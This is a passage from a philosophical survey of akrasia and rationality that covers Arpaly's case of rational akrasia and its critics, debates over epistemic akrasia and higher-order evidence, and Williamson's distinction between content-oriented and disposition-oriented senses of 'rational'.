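Safaei uses an example from Paulina Sliwa to discuss what responding to a reason requires. Jean's friend has missed her bus and will be late for an important meeting, so Jean drives her there to save her the embarrassment. That is a good reason to help, and it is why Jean helps. But Jean might have driven her friend even if she'd had something far more important to do. If so, it is partly an accident that she did the right thing. So the know-how that Safaei requires for responding to a reason has to be reliable, even if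 the person doesn't believe that she has the reason.

This lets us distinguish Emily from Dana. Dana would have quit even if she had been a gifted chemist, as long as her horoscope said the same thing. With Emily, we need to know whether she would have stayed if the work had suited her and she had merely been tired. If her moods generally follow how well her work suits her, quitting was a response to her reasons. If any hard winter would have made her quit, she was mostly lucky, even though her unhappiness had good causes this time.

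Zoë Johnson King has argued for a stricter condition, on which someone does a thing by accident if she has no idea that she is doing a thing of that kind. On this condition, if Huck has no idea that he is doing right, he does right by accident. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, answers that the condition is too strict, using the example of steering a bicycle. To turn left without skidding, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right. Most cyclists do this without knowing it, but it is no accident, since they learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to. Holton doubts that the comparison fits Huck, though. Cyclists don't notice the movement because it is too quick, whereas Huck has plenty of time to notice how he treats Jim and to wonder why.

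### Whether they still believed the analysis

Holton thinks that Huck isn't akratic. Some ten years after finishing the novel, Twain read the episode aloud on a lecture tour and added a line in which Huck says he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If Huck could not tell, he had no settled judgment to act against. Huck does say afterwards that he did wrong, but Holton suggests that he may only mean wrong according to his conscience, which Huck later compares to a stupid dog. This is close to the inverted-commas use of "ought" that Hare described.

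Tenenbaum doubts more generally that Huck's gloomy remarks show what he really judged best. If Huck did the right thing for the right reasons, it is unclear why we should trust those remarks over his behaviour. Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. That is fair, since she could invent a boy who fits her description of Huck. But Tenenbaum questions whether one can simply stipulate what such a boy judges best, and the same question applies to Emily and Sam.

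Holton accepts that akrasia often leads people to act rightly, because the judgment they go against was mistaken. But he thinks that "moral blindsight", his term for doing right for the right moral reasons without being aware of it, must be rare, because people like to think well of themselves and so have an incentive to notice their good motives. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder also cited Oskar Schindler, who in Steven Spielberg's film regards his own rescues as weakness of will. Holton replies that the book behind the film, which drew on interviews with people who had worked for Schindler, describes someone who always knew why he was saving people.

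Emily's case is easier to believe than Huck's on this point. She sees her motive in an unflattering light, as a lack of perseverance. She also knows she is unhappy and only misjudges what her unhappiness shows. It seems quite ordinary for a person to tell herself for years that she is lazy when she is in the wrong job.

### The reply that something is still wrong

Philosophers who think akrasia is always irrational can grant that Emily was right to leave. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can still fault her for concluding that her reasons favoured staying and then ignoring that conclusion. On this view, a person who does this has gone wrong in her practical thinking, even if her conclusion was mistaken. Brunero (2013), in *Rational Akrasia*, likewise argues that Audi and the philosophers who followed him have not shown that akrasia can be rational. McIntyre herself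 later thought that her 1990 paper had neglected this procedural side of rationality.

The reply does not refute the comparative claim, because Arpaly can agree that acting against one's own conclusion is a defect and still think that staying would have been a worse one. To refute her, defenders of the traditional view would need to show that this defect outweighs any number of conflicts with the person's other beliefs and desires. That is hard to believe about Sam, who would have to move to a cave to avoid the defect.

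Joshi (2017) tries to satisfy both sides. He agrees that akratic agents are always irrational, but says that people like Huck fail theoretically rather than practically. On his view, a person's total evidence determines both what it is rational for her to believe and what it is rational for her to intend. Huck's evidence supports helping Jim, so his intention is rational and his mistake is believing that he ought to turn Jim in. Julia Markovits similarly blames the "deeply flawed" process by which Huck formed that belief.

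This works only if the judgment is always the faulty part. Safaei points out that Arpaly's agents all have judgments open to rational criticism, and he constructs a case in which the agent's judgment is not. Jane's emotions reliably lead her to do what is morally right, though she does not know this. In her first year studying philosophy, a professor persuades her with sophisticated arguments that it is never permissible to break a promise. She then meets someone in urgent need whom she can help only by breaking one. She concludes that she must keep the promise, but her emotions lead her to help anyway, and she reproaches herself for being weak.

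Safaei thinks Jane's belief is reasonable, since a first-year student can't be expected to find the flaw in a clever argument. Safaei also thinks her act is a competent response to the other person's need. If so, Jane is like the climber with the guidebook. She seems plainly irrational, although neither her belief nor her act is at fault by itself.

Jane's belief is easier to excuse than to accept as fully reasonable. Most people who met an argument for abandoning someone in urgent need would take its conclusion as a sign that the argument was bad, even if they couldn't find the flaw. Safaei replies that Jane has no evidence that her emotions are reliable, and that she may have read research suggesting that moral emotions in general are not. If he is right, faulting the judgment will not explain every case. An admirer of Arpaly could still insist that Jane did better to help than to walk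 past, and Safaei admits that whether to call her particular failing a failure of rationality may be a question of wording.

### Hinchman's alternative

Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, thinks Arpaly has noticed something important but described it wrongly. He understands rationality as coherence, so for him "rational akrasia" is a contradiction in terms. But a person can get out of an akratic state in two ways. She can bring her intention into line with her judgment, which Hinchman, using Kolodny's metaphor, calls reasoning downstream. Or she can reason upstream, treating her failure to act on the judgment as a basis for giving it up.

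Emily could reason upstream by noticing that she has decided to persevere every year and has found persevering harder each time. She might begin to suspect that her decisions have been missing something, and for that reason stop believing that she should stay. Hinchman says this counts as reasoning only if she drops the judgment out of reasonable mistrust of herself, rather than forgetfulness, confusion or "perverse self-rebellion".

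Hinchman thinks Arpaly overlooked this possibility because she takes the judgment as given. When she asks whether Emily, who judges that she should stay, is more rational to stay or to go, she reads the enkratic requirement in its narrow-scope form. On the wide-scope reading, Emily can also comply by giving up her judgment, and Hinchman argues that any reason to think she should not follow the judgment then becomes a reason to abandon it. At this point, he says, "We simply lose grip on Arpaly's comparative question."

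Hinchman's account has a practical advantage over Arpaly's because people can use it while they are deliberating. Nora can't decide to be akratic for good reasons, but she can ask herself why she keeps reaching for the phone. The account is also open to abuse, since anybody who doesn't feel like going to the dentist could decide to mistrust the judgment that he should go. Using the account well depends on knowing when self-mistrust is reasonable, and that seems to require a way to tell whether reluctance is a response to reasons or merely to discomfort. The same problem came up with Emily and Dana.

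The comparative question also remains. Emily kept her judgment and quit anyway, even though Hinchman is right that she couldn't choose to keep the judgment and ignore it. An observer can compare this with what would have happened if she had kept the judgment and gone back to the laboratory, even if a third course was better than both. Hinchman can say that Emily was incoherent when she quit and became coherent when she finally dropped the judgment, but this leaves open how bad it was to be incoherent in the meantime.

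### What is left of the dispute

Distinguishing structural from substantive rationality resolves some of the disagreement. McIntyre argued in 1990 that the akratic agent may be doing what she has most reason to do, while her opponents argue that such an agent's attitudes conflict. Both claims can be true of Nora. The same distinction helps resolve a parallel dispute among philosophers about beliefs.

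But Arpaly's argument is not purely substantive, because her claim that quitting fits the rest of Emily's beliefs and desires is itself about coherence. As Hinchman notes, she means coherence among a person's mental states in general, while he is concerned with the narrower match between a judgment and the intention that should follow from it. So even people who care only about coherence have to decide whether one mismatch involving a better judgment matters more than many mismatches elsewhere. Arpaly seems to have the stronger case, at least when the person made the judgment without considering most of what they believe and want, because a judgment's claim to authority rests on the person having taken those things into account.

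Anyone who wants a single verdict on Nora's booking must also say how the two kinds of rationality combine. Kauppinen uses the examples of three women who all seem irrational to show how hard it is to give one account of irrationality.

Anna can have an operation today, with five minutes of mild pain, or tomorrow, with seven. She believes she has most reason to have it today, but she intends to have it tomorrow. Beate intends to buy shoes today and believes she must leave now to do so, but she does not intend to leave now. Cecile can have an operation today, with five minutes of mild pain, or tomorrow, with an hour of agony. She chooses tomorrow. Her attitudes are perfectly coherent, because tomorrow is a Tuesday and she believes she has no reason to avoid pain on future Tuesdays.

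If irrationality means going against one's own view of one's reasons, Anna is irrational. But this account may not cover Beate, who need not have any view about her reasons, and it doesn't cover Cecile, who does what she thinks she should. If irrationality means incoherence, the account covers Anna and Beate but not Cecile. An account based on responding to reasons can easily explain Cecile's mistake, but it has to explain why incoherence seems irrational even when a person's response happens to be correct.

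Anna and Cecile also illustrate why Arpaly's comparison is attractive. Anna goes against her analysis and suffers two minutes of mild pain, while Cecile follows hers and suffers an hour of agony. Kauppinen agrees with Parfit that Cecile's choice is much more foolish, and that we can't call Anna irrational, in the ordinary sense of the word, without saying the same of Cecile. If Cecile had akratically chosen today's operation, it would be strange to say that she had become less rational.

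Kauppinen proposes that rationality requires people to form competent perceptions of their reasons from their evidence, and to adopt the attitudes that correspond to those perceptions. Anna goes against a competent perception. On Kauppinen's view, Beate does too, because intending an end involves seeing a reason to take the steps one believes necessary for it. Cecile acts on an incompetent perception.

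The proposal does not immediately settle Emily's case. Her belief that she should stay is not a competent perception of her reasons, but her restlessness might be part of one, since Kauppinen allows people to take something as a reason without having an explicit belief about it. They must in some way endorse its influence, though it may be enough that it would still move them if they realised it was doing so. On the day she quit, Emily thought of her unhappiness as something to overcome. But if someone had told her that it came from being in the wrong field, she might well have called that a good reason to leave.

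## Beliefs held against one's own verdict on the evidence

So far Nora's mistake has been her own fault, because she misread a leaflet. Suppose instead that she read it correctly and saw that it favoured surgery, but a nurse she had every reason to trust told her, wrongly, that she had mixed up two columns. Nora accepted the correction and concluded that physiotherapy was better. This analysis is as mistaken as the old one, but she reached it reasonably, so it may have more authority over what she does.

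Epistemologists have studied this question most closely for beliefs. A person is epistemically akratic if she believes something while also believing that her evidence does not justify it. Whether that can be rational depends largely on how people should respond to signs that they have reasoned badly.

### The tired detective

Sophie Horowitz's 2014 paper on epistemic akrasia describes a police detective trying to identify a jewel thief. He knows that his evidence strongly supports one of the many suspects. Late one night, after hours of studying the evidence, he concludes that the thief is Lucy, and he has read the evidence correctly. But his partner, whom he has good reason to trust, tells him that his late-night reasoning is usually sloppy and that he is probably wrong about what the evidence supports.

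The codes, photographs and letters are first-order evidence because they bear on who stole the jewels. The partner's remark is higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines as evidence bearing on a believer's "rational capacities, epistemic performance, or evidential situation". She has not named another suspect or disputed any of the photographs. Her remark is misleading because he reasoned well tonight, but he has no way of knowing that.

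If he accepts her warning and still believes that Lucy did it, he is epistemically akratic. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) sorts philosophers' answers into three groups.

| | Should he still believe that Lucy did it? | Should he believe that his evidence doesn't justify this? |
|---|---|---|
| **Defeat views** | No | Yes |
| **Right-reason view** | Yes | No |
| **Level-splitting views** | He may | He may |

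### Giving up the belief

Richard Feldman and Horowitz hold versions of the defeat view, on which the partner's warning removes the detective's justification for believing that Lucy did it. Christensen illustrates the view's appeal with a case in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2024). Anya, a medical resident, works out a drug dosage and then learns that she has been awake for 30 hours. She knows that she often miscalculates when tired. She should clearly become less confident in the dosage, even if the patient's chart supports it.

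It is harder to say how the warning does this. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a table, the table's red appearance is no longer a good sign that it is red. But the partner's remark does not change the connection between the letters and Lucy, and a well-rested colleague with the same file should still conclude that Lucy did it. Christensen thinks this is a different kind of defeat, which limits how far people may rely on their own thinking. The drawback is that the detective must abandon a conclusion that his codes and letters strongly support.

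### Giving up the verdict

Michael Titelbaum argues that a person cannot rationally be mistaken about what rationality requires of her. He calls this the fixed point thesis. Applied to the detective, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rationality never permits someone to have an attitude together with the belief that rationality forbids that attitude.
2. Suppose that rationality requires the detective to believe that Lucy did it, but also permits him to believe, mistakenly, that it forbids this.
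3. Every set of attitudes that rationality permits him to have must then include the belief about Lucy, because rationality requires it.
4. So at least one permitted set includes both the belief about Lucy and the belief that rationality forbids it.
5. This contradicts the first step, so rationality does not permit the mistaken verdict.

Defenders of defeat can accept all of this. They can say that once the partner has spoken, rationality no longer requires the detective to believe that Lucy did it, so his verdict is not a mistake. The conclusion that he should keep the belief and reject the verdict follows only if a misleading warning cannot change what rationality requires here.

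Titelbaum supports the thesis by arguing that anyone can work out by reflection, without observation, what her situation rationally requires. He holds that this a priori justification is "ultimately empirically indefeasible", meaning that no observation or testimony can defeat it. Christensen replies that people reason with brains that can malfunction, whatever they are reasoning about. Even a perfect reasoner cannot learn by reflection alone that her brain is working properly, so she has to take evidence of a malfunction seriously.

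Worsnip, in *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited* (2026), calls the idea of indefeasible a priori justification "wild" because it implies that he should be completely certain of the true answers to the hardest questions in philosophy. He adds that it would not cover every case, because people can also be misled about what their evidence is, and nobody can settle that by reflection alone. Skipper defends the idea in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, arguing that people should always be certain about what they should believe, and that this does not make them insensitive to higher-order evidence.

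### Keeping both

Level-splitters think that the detective may keep both beliefs. In Coates, in *Rational Epistemic Akrasia*, the argument is that someone can have sufficient evidence for a belief and also for the judgment that the belief is irrational. Brian Weatherson defends a similar view. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, presents the problem as a paradox, in which four claims all look plausible but cannot all be true:

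1. A belief is rational if and only if it fits the person's evidence.
2. Evidence can be radically misleading about what it supports.
3. If the first two claims are true, the enkratic principles are false.
4. The enkratic principles are true.

The enkratic principles here are wide-scope rules against having a belief one thinks rationality forbids, or lacking a belief one thinks it requires. Lasonen-Aarnio rejects the fourth claim. Replacing the first claim with another theory of rational belief would not help much, because most theories allow rational but false beliefs, including false beliefs about whether one has met the theory's own conditions.

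The enkratic principles also give odd results in ordinary situations. Suppose you are sure that your evidence makes some claim either very likely or very unlikely, but you have no idea which. Suspending judgment seems sensible, but the principles forbid it because you are certain that your evidence doesn't support it.

### Dismissing every warning

Horowitz objects that a level-splitting detective could reason his way out of any criticism. He believes that Lucy did it and that his evidence doesn't support this. He can conclude that his evidence must be misleading and say, like Horowitz's imagined akratic, "I must have lucked out!" He could answer every later warning in the same way, using the belief that the warning was about. He might also make strange bets, offering nine to one that Lucy is guilty while betting heavily that those odds are irrational.

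Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, note that the objection combines two beliefs, and that a conclusion drawn from two likely claims may be less likely than either. If each claim is 90 per cent likely, both together may be only 80 per cent likely. This helps the level-splitter a little, but 80 per cent is still high enough to make the detective's conclusion about his luck look suspicious.

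A better reply starts from an exception that Horowitz herself allows, based on Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with no marks on its face. In one version, the hand is at minute 20, and you know that a glance lets you place it only to within a minute. Your evidence leaves open 19, 20 and 21, which we can assume are equally likely. The probability that the hand is at 19 or 21 is then two-thirds. But if it were at 19, your evidence would leave open 18, 19 and 20, and the probability of "19 or 21" would be only one-third. The same is true if it were at 21. So you should think that "19 or 21" is probably true and also that your evidence probably makes it unlikely.

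Lasonen-Aarnio points out that anyone who accepts such exceptions must also explain how a person can rationally think her evidence is misleading. Horowitz's explanation is that you can tell in advance that your evidence about the clock will not be a good guide to the truth. The detective cannot tell this about his letters and photographs.

Even so, it would not be sensible for the detective to ignore his partner. Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that something is wrong with akratic believers, but she thinks the fault lies in their dispositions, not in the rationality of their beliefs. Defenders of defeat will find it odd to separate the two, since the detective needs advice about what to believe.

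### Christensen's two believers

Christensen agrees with the defeat view about Anya, but thinks that other people can be rationally akratic. His first example is Berto, a graduate student helping to test a drug. The drug makes people mistake valid arguments for invalid ones and vice versa, while they still feel clear-headed. Berto has cringed at videos of himself confidently giving wrong answers. Today, without his knowledge, the pills are placebos, so the valid argument in front of him looks valid. Given what he knows about the drug, he concludes that the argument is invalid.

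Berto also accepts a theory of rationality that Christensen assumes is correct. Under this theory, a person in Berto's position should first assess the argument correctly and then adjust for the evidence that the drug reverses such assessments. If the argument were invalid, that person would see that it was invalid, adjust, and conclude that it was valid. Berto thinks the argument is invalid. So he thinks that the rational conclusion would be "valid" and that his own belief is irrational.

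In the second example, Chitra's epistemology professors teach her that only deductive reasoning makes beliefs rational, though beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate. The theory is false, but she reasonably accepts it because the professors are experts and have an answer to every objection. At lunch she is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as all her earlier ones have, but she thinks this confidence is irrational.

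Anya's tiredness is a reason to think her belief about the dosage is both irrational and false. Berto takes the irrationality of his belief as a sign that it is true, and Chitra does not think the irrationality of hers has anything to do with bread. Berto and Chitra don't have to dismiss a warning, so Horowitz's objection doesn't apply to them as it does to the detective. Berto believes what he does because he takes the warning about the drug seriously.

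If Christensen is right, some weaker principles fail too. Kevin Dorst's Simple Trust implies that, supposing the rational level of confidence in a claim is at most *x*, your own confidence in it should be at most *x*. Writing *n* for "the sandwich will nourish me", Cr for Chitra's confidence and Pr for the rational level of confidence, the rule for *x* = 0.7 is:

Cr(*n*, supposing Pr(*n*) ≤ 0.7) ≤ 0.7

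Chitra breaks it, because supposing that high confidence would be irrational does not make her worry about lunch.

Grajner and Schmidt, in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*, offer an argument that would count against her. They say that believing something on the basis of evidence, rather than merely happening to believe what the evidence supports, involves appreciating that the evidence justifies the belief. An akratic believer would then contradict herself, believing both that her evidence supports the belief and that it doesn't. This seems right about the detective if he goes on relying on the letters. It is less convincing about Chitra, who can appreciate that her past sandwiches make this one likely to be safe without thinking that they make her belief rational.

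It is less clear that Chitra is going against her own verdict in the sense that matters for Nora, because she may think her belief is irrational by her professors' standard and still think it is the right belief to have, all things considered. Christensen replies that her professors are still talking about rationality, since several respectable theories make rationality depend on things other than accuracy. Even so, his examples are clearest where the believer can defend her belief by another standard, accuracy.

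### When evidence and coherence conflict

Worsnip gives an example of the opposite mismatch. Mabel is helping her great-aunt, the detective Miss Marple, investigate a murder. The clues do not implicate anyone. Miss Marple, who is hardly ever wrong about such things, mistakenly tells Mabel that the clues support believing that the vicar did it.

The testimony Mabel hears is some evidence against the vicar, but it bears more directly on what the clues support. Even if an infallible oracle told her that her evidence supported the vicar's guilt, he might be innocent, since evidence can mislead. Worsnip infers that in some versions of the case, Mabel should believe that her evidence supports the vicar's guilt even though it is too weak to justify believing that he is guilty. Responding correctly to her evidence would then make her incoherent. This conflict is hard to remove by appealing to defeat,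 because Mabel has no justified belief in the vicar's guilt for the testimony to defeat.

Worsnip used to think nothing could settle such conflicts. He now thinks coherence takes precedence here, because Mabel has an excuse for departing from her evidence but none for being incoherent. She cannot know that she is in this situation, since she would then have to know that Miss Marple was wrong. But she could know that it is incoherent to think her evidence requires a belief and not to hold that belief. Worsnip also argues that she cannot suspend judgment as a proper response to her evidence while she believes that her evidence forbids this. He concludes that there is a good sense in which Mabel ought to believe the vicar did it, although her evidence does not support this belief.

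The argument doesn't extend to every conflict. Suppose a historian's book makes 300 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Her evidence supports believing each claim and also believing that at least one is false, but these 301 beliefs are inconsistent. Unlike Mabel, she can know all this, so she cannot plead ignorance. Worsnip is tempted to say that her evidence permits her to believe that the book contains an error but does not require it. He admits that he may find this attractive mainly because it avoids the conclusion that everybody is irrational, since anyone with many uncertain beliefs is in the historian's position.

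In *Embracing Incoherence* (2026), Field argues that people should believe what their evidence supports, even when it supports a falsehood about rationality, and should also do what rationality really requires. On this view, Mabel should believe that her evidence supports the vicar's guilt but not believe that he is guilty. Field does not regard this as a dilemma, because Mabel meets every requirement that applies to her by being incoherent in this way.

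Field compares two students whose teacher presents strong arguments for a false theory of rationality. One ignores the arguments and rejects the theory because it seems "silly". The other finds no flaw in them and accepts the theory, but finds it so counterintuitive that she does not reason as it demands. Her beliefs are incoherent, yet she has clearly thought better than the first student. But the first student was lazy as well as coherent, so the comparison doesn't show that the second would be less rational if she noticed the conflict and began to doubt the theory.

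Another of Field's examples has the same limitation. Two men spend the night reading conspiracy theories and then see a BBC report that contradicts the theories. One dismisses the report and stays coherent. The other believes it but keeps the theories for now, and his puzzlement gives him a reason to investigate. Field says that this man's incoherence should ideally be the beginning of inquiry, not the end. That is a good case for not rushing to make one's beliefs coherent, but a weaker one for Mabel's remaining incoherent indefinitely.

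### From belief to action

Nora's analysis is itself a belief, so some of this applies to her directly. If she learned that she often misreads medical leaflets when she is in pain, a defender of defeat would say she should become less confident that physiotherapy was better. Booking surgery might then not be akratic. But while the detective can stop believing that Lucy did it without accusing anybody else, Nora's knee will go on hurting while she suspends judgment, so postponing the decision is itself an option with drawbacks.

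Worsnip's first argument also seems to apply to her. When the nurse misled her, she could not have known that her analysis was wrong, so she had an excuse for following it. When she carelessly misread the leaflet, she could have checked. Following her analysis is therefore more defensible after a reasonable mistake than after a careless one, although an excuse does not mean that the leaflet supports physiotherapy.

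His second argument is more troublesome for Arpaly. If people cannot properly respond to reasons while believing that those reasons forbid what they are doing, then Emily did not properly respond to her reasons for leaving chemistry. Worsnip defends the premise by saying that a proper response requires some understanding of why one's reasons support it. Someone who keeps a lunch date only because she thinks promise-breakers get hit by tornadoes has not properly responded to her promise. But she has a false idea of why promises matter, while Emily has no theory about her unhappiness and may simply be sensitive to its causes. Field argues in the opposite direction, from action to belief. If Huck can deserve full praise for helping Jim while believing it is wrong, it should be less surprising that an incoherent believer can be rational.

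Some philosophers doubt that the two kinds of akrasia are comparable. *Disclaiming Epistemic Akrasia* (Campos, 2020) discusses arguments against the existence of the epistemic kind. David Owens argued in 2002 that it is impossible, because akrasia has to be free and deliberate. He accepted that people's beliefs can diverge from their verdicts about what it is reasonable to believe, but denied that people control their beliefs as they control their actions. Nora could have put the phone down, whereas a detective who cannot give up his belief about Lucy has not chosen to keep it. This difference is a good reason not to treat him as a model for Nora, but it does not show that his two beliefs cannot coexist, and epistemic akrasia as defined here requires only that they do.

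Jonathan Adler, also writing in 2002, challenges the mismatch itself. Nora still dreads the wait after she has decided that it matters less than the risk of infection, so the dread can still move her. Adler says evidence is different because settling on a conclusion usually involves explaining away the evidence against it. Once a detective decides that the butler left fingerprints on the safe while dusting it, he is no longer tempted to suspect the butler because of them. And someone fully aware that his evidence for a belief is inadequate will find it hard to keep believing it. This argument fits the detective better than Chitra, who thinks her evidence is a perfectly good guide to whether the sandwich is safe.

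Hawthorne and colleagues say that their counterexamples adapt easily to action. In one, you see a beautiful ship through a clear window, and later see an indistinct ship through a dirty one. You don't realise that they are the same ship, so you think you ought not to believe that the second is beautiful. Nora might book an "arthroscopy" while thinking that she ought not to have surgery, because she does not know that an arthroscopy is surgery. She would not be irrational, but neither would she be akratic in Davidson's sense, since she would not know that she was choosing the option she had judged worse.

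Christensen's examples are harder to adapt. If someone offered Berto a prize for the right answer, he would say "invalid" while thinking "valid" was the rational answer. He would be acting against his view of what is rational, but not against his judgment of what is best, because he expects "invalid" to win. Nora cannot defend the booking this way, because if she expected surgery to be better for her overall, she would no longer think physiotherapy was the better option.

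## Judging the person separately from the act

Someone can call Nora's booking irrational without thinking that she is an irrational person. The word seems to mean something different when we apply it to a person than when we apply it to an act, and anyone who wants to keep both uses has to explain how they are related.

### One lapse and a systemic failure

In *Predictably Irrational?*, Quassim Cassam treats it as a platitude that rational people sometimes make irrational choices. To call a person irrational, he writes, "implies some kind of systemic failure", and a single bad choice doesn't amount to one. He thinks Scanlon's account respects this platitude. For Scanlon, a rational creature can recognise reasons, assess them and be moved by them. When such a creature judges that its reasons count decisively against an attitude, it generally gives up that attitude. It can fail to do so on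 one occasion and still do so in general, so Nora can be a rational person who made an irrational booking.

Cassam uses the distinction against the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who argues that people are predictably irrational. One of Ariely's examples is a subscription offer from *The Economist*: the website for $59, the print magazine for $125, or both for $125. In a survey of management students at MIT, 84 per cent chose both, 16 per cent chose the website, and nobody chose print alone. Without the print-only option, 68 per cent chose the website and 32 per cent chose both. The print-only option had made the bundle look like a bargain. Cassam replies that these students never chose anything they thought they had good reason not to choose, so their choices were not irrational in Scanlon's sense. Even if the choices had been irrational, it would not follow that the students were, because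 people who are swayed by a decoy may still be able to recognise reasons and respond to them.

This is convincing as an objection to Ariely, but it sets a very high bar for calling anyone irrational, since the person would have to be incapable of being moved by reasons. In ordinary speech we also use the word for people who can be moved by reasons but seldom are. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Cassam quotes, says that the word suggests impulsiveness, emotionality and a stubborn resistance to reasonable argument, and people can have all of these traits and still be able to reason.

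Cassam accepts that there must be some limit to how irrational someone's attitudes can be before we doubt the person's rationality, but he does not say where it is. Counting lapses would not be enough to find it. A smoker who has twenty cigarettes a day, each time thinking it would be better not to, acts akratically 7,300 times a year, but she may be very sensible about everything else. Someone who goes against his own judgment only a few times a month, but about money, health, work and friends, may have the more systemic problem.

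### Williamson's two senses of "rational"

Williamson (2017), in *Ambiguous Rationality*, observes that people reason in both directions between agents and acts. They judge someone rational because of what she does and believes, and they judge a belief or an act rational because it is what a rational person would go in for. To work out the right thing to do, one might ask what Nelson Mandela would do, or Elinor Dashwood in *Sense and Sensibility*. Williamson thinks that this habit runs two standards together. For beliefs, they are roughly these:

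- **Content-oriented:** Believing *p* is rational if and only if your evidence supports *p*.
- **Disposition-oriented:** Believing *p* is rational if and only if a person with a general disposition to fit their beliefs to their evidence would believe *p*, given your circumstances and your evidence.

The person in the disposition-oriented definition is more rational than a normal human, but not perfectly rational. A perfectly rational mathematician in 1900 would have proved Fermat's Last Theorem immediately and so believed it, but it presumably wasn't rational for the actual mathematicians of 1900 to believe it, since they had no proof.

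Williamson thinks that philosophers and others use "rational" by both standards at once and combine the results. This commits them to a principle he calls the equivalence schema: your evidence supports *p* if and only if someone with that general disposition would believe *p* in your place. The principle doesn't contain the word "rational", so no definition of rationality can make it true.

A person disposed to follow the evidence may still fail to follow it, because dispositions do not always operate. A fragile vase is disposed to break when struck, but it won't break if someone has packed it in bubble wrap.

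Williamson's counterexample is Innocent, a normal rational agent and an excellent mathematician. Someone points a brain-scrambler at her, a device that does no permanent damage but occasionally alters the contents of her unconscious short-term memory, so that some of her calculations go wrong. Williamson compares it to a prankster who stands behind her during a long calculation on paper and changes some of the figures whenever she looks away. One scrambled piece of reasoning leads Innocent to conclude that 179 is prime and also that it is not. The device scrambles her check for contradictions too, so she notices nothing wrong. She announces the result confidently, and would give it as her answer in a test on which her career depended.

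A contradiction has zero probability on any evidence, so no evidence supports it, and Innocent's belief is about as bad as a belief can be by the content-oriented standard. But Williamson assumes that the device works deterministically, so any other competent person doing the same calculation in the same situation would have made the same errors. Innocent therefore believes exactly what a rational person would have believed in her place, so the equivalence schema is false. The schema also fails in the other direction if the device makes her refuse to believe a tautology, which any evidence supports. The example does not depend on mathematics. The device could instead make Innocent draw wild conclusions from good evidence about job candidates, and she might then appoint the wrong one.

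The example works only if Innocent is still a rational person while the scrambler is on. Williamson thinks she is, because simply switching it off would let her calculate as well as ever. One could object that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. Castles became more vulnerable when gunpowder arrived, although their walls were the same. If the scrambler takes away Innocent's rational disposition in a similar way, she is no longer a rational person with an irrational belief, and Williamson accepts that his argument would then fail. The prankster version seems to avoid this objection, since tampering with a mathematician's notes does not take away her skill.

 

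The two standards are easy to confuse. Stewart Cohen and Juan Comesaña describe someone who seems to see a red table, has no sign of trickery, and hears everyone else say they see it too, but still doesn't believe it is there. They call this person paradigmatically irrational, even if there is no red table. Williamson points out that they are applying the word "irrational" to the person. Showing that the evidence supports believing in the table takes a further argument. Likewise, when a trustworthy nurse misled Nora about the leaflet, a sensible person in her place might well have chosen physiotherapy, but that alone doesn't show that her evidence favoured it.

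An irrational person can also get things right. Someone's evidence may support a belief that he reached, in Williamson's words, in some "different and foolish way". Suppose a man ignores the stain spreading across his ceiling but believes his roof is leaking because a stranger on a bus told him that all roofs leak in March. His evidence supports the belief, and a rational person in his place would share it, so it meets both of Williamson's standards. But he still formed it irrationally, and he is an irrational person if he forms most of his beliefs this way.

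### From beliefs to acts

Williamson argues only about beliefs. He says that his argument "may well generalize to the case of action" but does not pursue this. Part of it extends easily, since an act could also be rational either because the agent's reasons support it or because someone generally disposed to act on her reasons would have done it in her place. If the scrambler made Nora miscount the weeks off work, she might choose the wrong treatment because she followed her sums, as any sensible patient would. Dana's reasons supported leaving her doctorate, but she still seems foolish because she left on account of a horoscope.

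But neither of them acts against her own verdict, and a similar case of akrasia is harder to construct. To make Nora akratic, the device would have to leave her conclusion alone and interfere between the conclusion and the phone call. If it makes her say "surgery" when she means to say "physiotherapy", she hasn't booked surgery intentionally. If it gives her an urge she cannot resist, she isn't acting freely. There may be no akratic case as clear as Innocent's, because any interference strong enough to show that Nora's character isn't at fault also makes it doubtful that she acted freely and intentionally.

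Ordinary lapses have causes such as pain, tiredness and twenty minutes of hold music, and it is unclear whether these only block a disposition, as bubble wrap does. Williamson mentions a man who is rational when sober and irrational when drunk. If he would start a fight when drunk, that doesn't show that fighting would be rational then, because he would not be a rational person at the time. If pain affected Nora in the same way, then no rational person booked the surgery. If pain only blocked her good disposition for a moment, she stayed rational throughout. But then we must apply the disposition-oriented standard carefully, or we will excuse every lapse by a sensible person as something a rational person did. A better test is what rational people would generally do with a sore knee and a slow clinic, and most of them would presumably stick to physiotherapy. Innocent has the better defence,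 since every competent calculator would have gone wrong where she did.

### The disposition shown on one occasion

In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio judges the disposition a person shows on a particular occasion, which is narrower than the person's character. A patient woman may snap at people when she is very tired and hungry, and an unkind man may be kind in certain situations. We can criticise the snapping as the product of a bad disposition without calling the woman bad-tempered.

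Lasonen-Aarnio (2024), in *The prescriptive and the hypological*, calls her general framework feasibilism. On this view, people should show the best dispositions that are feasible for "beings like us". She now publishes as Maria Lasonen, and in her book *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible* (Lasonen, 2026) she defends feasibilism for moral choices as well as beliefs.

Her main example resembles the tired detective. Lobelia is bored in a hut in the Pyrenees and passes the time with practice forensic cases. She reasons well and concludes that Penelope committed one of the crimes. A friend who specialises in expedition medicine then examines her and says she has hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning even though it still seems fine to them. The friend is mistaken, since people don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude, but Lobelia doesn't know this. Despite the diagnosis,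 she still believes Penelope did it.

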